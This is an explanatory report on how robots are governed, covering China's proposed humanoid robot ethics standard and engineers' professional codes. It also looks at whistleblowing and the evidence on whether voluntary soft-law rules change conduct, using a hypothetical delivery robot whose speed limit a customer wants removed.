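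### China's proposed standard for humanoid robots

China plans to make its standards binding from the start. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. Global Times (2026) reports that robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. Each robot would need a tamper-proof identifier, much as the 2006 Roadmap recommended. Robots would not be allowed to encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them.

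The proposal includes a one-touch control, but it turns off only the robot's emotional mode. A resident could stop the care robot from acting like a friend and still be unable to slow it down. The published summaries do not mention a general power for operators to restrict the robot or take control of it. The standard is one of nine, so such a power may appear in another. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) lists mechanical safety, recording systems and the management of the machines among the subjects of the others.

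Operator control does appear in a text without the same force, the ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots that the science ministry issued two days earlier. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, developers must provide for manual intervention and the transfer of control, so that people can pause, adjust or terminate a system when necessary. The word "adjust" allows for a slow mode as well as a stop. For robots that keep learning, developers must also define the limits of the robot's authority and the points at which a person has to confirm an action.

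The guidelines link control to autonomy in roughly the way the 2006 rule does. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that under the guidelines a robot's autonomy should help determine its risk grade and how closely people supervise it, and that developers should reassess the risks when its autonomy increases. But the guidelines are not a mandatory product standard, as N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) points out, so an inspector could not use them to keep a finished robot off the market.

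There is still time to move operator control into the binding text because, according to N1, the ministry is consulting on whether to start work, not on final wording, and each of the nine projects has 18 months for drafting. The main drafters of the ethics standard include the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, who know what is feasible but would also bear the cost of strict requirements. In October, a ministry official forecast that China would produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, Global Times reports. At that rate, manufacturers would build another 150,000 during the 18 months of drafting. A software update could give those robots a slow mode, but it could not add a separate limiter to their motor electronics.

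## What professional codes ask of engineers, and whether voluntary rules work

A product standard can require a robot to have a slow mode, but it can't oblige an engineer to object when a manager wants to remove that mode. That is a professional duty, which may also require the engineer to refuse a task, report a danger or withdraw a system, even if the robot has passed every test the customer asked for. Until a binding standard requires operator control, the 2006 rule depends on engineers who act on this duty.

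### General codes and codes for roboticists

Two general codes cover many of the people who build robots. IEEE members agree to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. They also agree to make honest claims based on the available data, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

The code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, is more specific. ACM (2018) obliges computing professionals to report any sign of a risk that might cause harm. If leaders do nothing, professionals may have to blow the whistle, although ACM tells them to assess the situation first because a misguided report can itself do harm. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it at all.

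That last duty applies in nearly the same circumstances as the 2006 rule but requires something different. The 2006 rule would let a company sell an unpredictable robot with a speed control for the operator and never examine it again, while the ACM code would require the company's engineers to keep examining it.

Roboticist Laurel Riek and philosopher Don Howard wrote *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014) for people who work on robots that interact with humans, including product managers and marketers, who often promise customers what a robot will do. The code requires status indicators and "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as far as reasonable design objectives allow. It calls predictable behaviour desirable but does not require it. Riek and Howard also recommend planned handovers to a human controller so that operators keep their skills, much as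 Bainbridge did for industrial plants. But their principles include no duty to report a danger or refuse a task. Most of them describe what a good robot is like, so the code resembles a design guide more than a code of conduct.

The European Parliament annexed a voluntary code for robotics engineers to its resolution of 16 February 2017, together with model licences for designers and users. The code's duty to disclose dangers promptly matches IEEE's almost word for word, and the designers' licence repeats Riek and Howard's phrase about kill switches. The licence goes further than IEEE's code and Riek and Howard's by prohibiting designers from deploying a robot without safeguarding "the safety, efficacy and reversibility" of its operation, and by requiring a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before they test a robot in a real environment.

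Reversibility means the robot has a model of which actions it can undo and how. This would help if the robot had put a box on the wrong shelf, but not if it had knocked someone over. Kill switches also need careful design, because cutting the power to a balancing humanoid makes it fall. The qualification about reasonable design objectives lets designers replace an abrupt cut-off with a controlled descent, but it could also let them leave out the switch because it costs too much.

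According to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), the Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots, but the Commission could refuse the request if it gave reasons. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, marks the procedure as completed, but the Commission never proposed that directive. It proposed the AI Act in 2021 and an AI liability directive in 2022, then withdrew the liability proposal in 2025. The model licences never became binding, so engineers can choose to follow the designers' licence, but no authority can revoke it.

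### An untested robot in a crowd

Suppose a company has tested a delivery robot only in hospital corridors, with at most three people around it. A shopping centre buys several and asks the company to remove their speed limit of 0.5 metres per second so they can travel at 1.5 metres per second. One of the company's engineers discovers that nobody has tested the robot in a crowd.

If the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 22.5 centimetres to stop from the lower speed and 1.43 metres from the higher one. Shoppers on a Saturday are often closer together than the longer distance. A collision at the higher speed would also involve nine times as much kinetic energy.

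| Text | What it requires of the engineer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Disclose the danger promptly and make no claims about crowds without data | Whom to tell, and whether to refuse |
| ACM | Report the risk, and reassess it or don't deploy | How much reassessment is enough |
| Riek and Howard | Provide a kill switch and status indicators | Whether to report or refuse |
| European Parliament, engineers' code | Disclose the danger promptly and take precautions | Whether to refuse |
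| European Parliament, designers' licence | Don't deploy without safeguarding safety, and consult an ethics committee before testing among shoppers | What to do if the customer removes the limit |

The engineer should tell the customer as well as the manager. IEEE doesn't specify whom engineers must tell about a danger, but ACM requires full disclosure of a system's limitations to "the appropriate parties", which clearly include a shopping centre about to deploy robots among its visitors. The test records may be confidential. ACM allows professionals to disclose confidential evidence of a violation of the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to appropriate authorities. The engineer could therefore take the records to a safety regulator but not post them online.

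The designers' licence is the strictest of these texts, but a customer can get round it. If the shopping centre can change the speed limit, the company might deploy a safe robot that becomes dangerous a day later. The users' licence forbids turning a robot into a weapon or using it in ways that violate legal or ethical principles, but it doesn't mention speed limits. It also requires users to be aware that a robot's perception may be limited, which is hard for a customer if nobody has disclosed what the tests left out.

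All five texts also omit the most practical answer, which is to restrict the robot. The engineer could keep the limit whenever shoppers are present and allow the higher speed before the centre opens. Meanwhile, after an ethics review, the company could test the robot among volunteers, starting slowly. The 2006 rule suggests this solution, but it lets operators set a limit and doesn't specify who may remove it. The engineer's professional duty partly settles that question, because an engineer who puts public safety first can't hand over the means to remove the limit before anyone has tested the robot without it.

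### When the employer overrules the engineer

The manager may still order the engineer to remove the limit. If overruling an engineer's judgement endangers life or property, America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. ACM makes the professional's own ethical judgement the final guide in deciding whether to work on an assignment. Neither organisation can stop the manager from giving the job to somebody else.

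The sanctions for engineers who comply with the manager are also weak. ACM treats violations of its code as inconsistent with membership, and *Upholding ACM's principles* (2021) concerns a case in which repeated violations led to expulsion and a ban. Expulsion may damage an engineer's reputation, but software engineers don't need to belong to ACM to work.

Engineers who object may lose their jobs. In the early 1970s, San Francisco's new rapid transit system, BART, fired three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train control. A few months later, a train received a wrong speed command, ran off the end of the track at Fremont and injured several people. IEEE supported the engineers in court in 1975. *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (Elden, 2015) lists two later cases in which IEEE supported members whose employers had fired them, one over flaws in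 an emergency dispatch system and the other over a defective breathing device for infants.

Elden, a long-standing member who campaigned on the issue, describes how IEEE then withdrew from such disputes. Starting in 1997, it closed its ethics hotline and legal support fund, and in 2005 it barred its ethics committee from disputes between employees and employers. IEEE now forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and it has a confidential line for reporting possible violations of its own rules and applicable law. The line may help someone report a fellow member, but it can't reinstate an engineer who loses their job at a robot company.

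Legislation can offer more protection. A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in several fields, including product safety. The directive may therefore protect the engineer if removing the speed limit breaks a safety law, but not if doing so breaks only a voluntary code.

Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a true profession, in which basic errors in a life-or-death system would count as malpractice. This would give engineers a strong reason to refuse instructions that would lead to such errors, and employers would find it harder to replace them with someone willing to comply. The proposal depends on standards that define a basic error. It could also make an engineer liable for a decision that a manager forced on them, so employers would have to share the liability.

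### Evidence on whether voluntary rules change conduct

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM code affected the decisions of 63 students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and were shown a short version of it. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to the responses of students or professionals in any scenario.

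This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. The comparison group also read about ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a code adds to a general reminder. The groups were small. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true effect of 30 percentage points. Participants also only stated what they would do. A code might help employees justify a refusal to their manager even if it doesn't change their own opinion.

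Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Forty-two of the professionals chose to build such software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards chose to build it, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may be more cautious, so this doesn't prove that learning about scandals changes decisions. Still, a robot company could cheaply add the Tempe crash to its training. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen engineers raised objections with managers but did not go to the authorities.

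Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. Several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no significant effect.

Most voluntary programmes have no visible means of enforcement. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University led a survey of 634 soft-law programmes on AI published from 2001 to 2019. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report that about 30% (roughly 190) publicly mention mechanisms for enforcement or implementation, such as staff training, internal committees and third-party checks. Only 23 of the 634 were professional guidelines or codes of conduct, according to *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the survey. The survey measures how seriously organisations planned for compliance rather than how many complied, because organisations may not use the mechanisms they mention, and some may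 have mechanisms they don't publicise.

A later study did measure compliance, though by AI companies rather than robot makers. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score was 53% and the highest was 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. The researchers relied on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept its security measures secret would have scored badly. Even so, the wide range of scores suggests that companies treated the same promises very differently.

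### How a voluntary rule gains force

Customers can make a voluntary rule a condition of sale. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that standards are not law but that the market makes companies follow them in practice. If customers or regulators demand certification, manufacturers have to comply. International standards also save manufacturers from redesigning a robot for each country.

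Franklin's claim is plausible for large buyers such as carmakers and hospitals, which can refuse to buy an uncertified robot. But A3 helps to develop the standards, so it has an interest in their success. Buyers can also press for weaker limits, as when a shopping centre wants a speed limit removed. And few soft-law programmes have tried to use purchasing power. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) found that only 44 of the 634 mention procurement. A hospital that wanted to enforce the 2006 rule could require in its contract that staff be able to cap each robot's speed, and pay only after testing this.

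Insurers can refuse to cover a robot that doesn't follow a guideline, or they can charge more. Suppose an insurer expects one claim of €300,000 per 1,000 robot-years with the speed limit and five without it. The expected cost per robot is €300 a year with the limit and €1,500 without it. If the higher speed earns the shopping centre an extra €3,000 a year per robot, the centre will pay the extra €1,200 and remove the limit. Refusing cover enforces the guideline more effectively than charging more, especially if the law makes insurance compulsory. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some robots. It also asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of companies that insure jointly or pay into a compensation fund, which would give those companies less reason to be careful.

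Accreditation works through institutions that need recognition. A body that accredits hospitals could require them to check every month that their robots can be stopped, and one that accredits engineering degrees could require students to practise cases like the untested robot. Publishers and funders have similar power. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant explains that leading journals publish stem cell research only if it follows agreed standards, which gives scientists a powerful reason to comply. Robotics journals could require an ethics review for experiments in public places, though this would have little influence on companies that don't publish.

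Courts can use voluntary standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Marchant points out that once principles are well established in an industry, a court may hold a company liable for damage caused by ignoring them. But following common practice in the industry is not always a defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't provide radios.

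The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the danger, P is the reduction in probability. If testing the delivery robot in crowds costs €40,000 and an injury costs €500,000, testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an injury by more than 8 percentage points. For a fleet of 100 robots, that is about 0.08 points per robot, because one set of tests serves them all.

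A court would probably also see the engineer's written warning, which would prove that the company knew about the missing tests. This gives managers a reason to act on such warnings, but also a reason to discourage engineers from writing them down. Courts usually intervene only after someone has been hurt.

Binding requirements still carry more weight in court than voluntary ones. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Failing to meet a voluntary requirement doesn't create that presumption.

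### Whether voluntary rules delay or weaken law

Critics object that companies may write voluntary rules to avoid stricter ones. The legal scholar Angela Daly told Tech Monitor that industry sometimes uses ethics to fend off regulation. *Soft law 2.0* describes how video game publishers created an age-rating system to keep the government out. The paper treats that motive as a useful incentive to comply, but the example also supports the critics, because the publishers did avoid legislation. Companies that write the rules can also omit any that would cost them money, which might include a speed limit on robots in crowds. Marchant concedes that guidelines work less well when following them reduces profits.

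Defenders reply that the alternative is often no rule at all. Marchant took part in discussions about nanotechnology in which some people insisted on hard law, and 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it. Governments also write many voluntary rules, and the public sector created 36% of the programmes in the survey. One of the latest government efforts is the American framework of June 2026 for reviewing frontier AI models before release, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a textbook example of soft law. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* adds that non-binding texts influence what people consider normal and are likely to shape later regulation.

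The 2017 resolution offers some support to both sides. In the European Parliament's debate, Michał Boni, who had written the civil liberties committee's opinion, argued that it was too early for strong regulation and preferred soft-law principles in a code of conduct. EU law now contains binding rules on human oversight and on recording a machine's safety decisions, both similar to requests in the resolution. The resolution may not have caused these rules, but the voluntary code evidently didn't prevent them. The duties of individual engineers, by contrast, remain voluntary nearly ten years later. Legislators could reduce the risk of delay by setting a date on which a voluntary rule becomes binding unless companies can show that they follow it.
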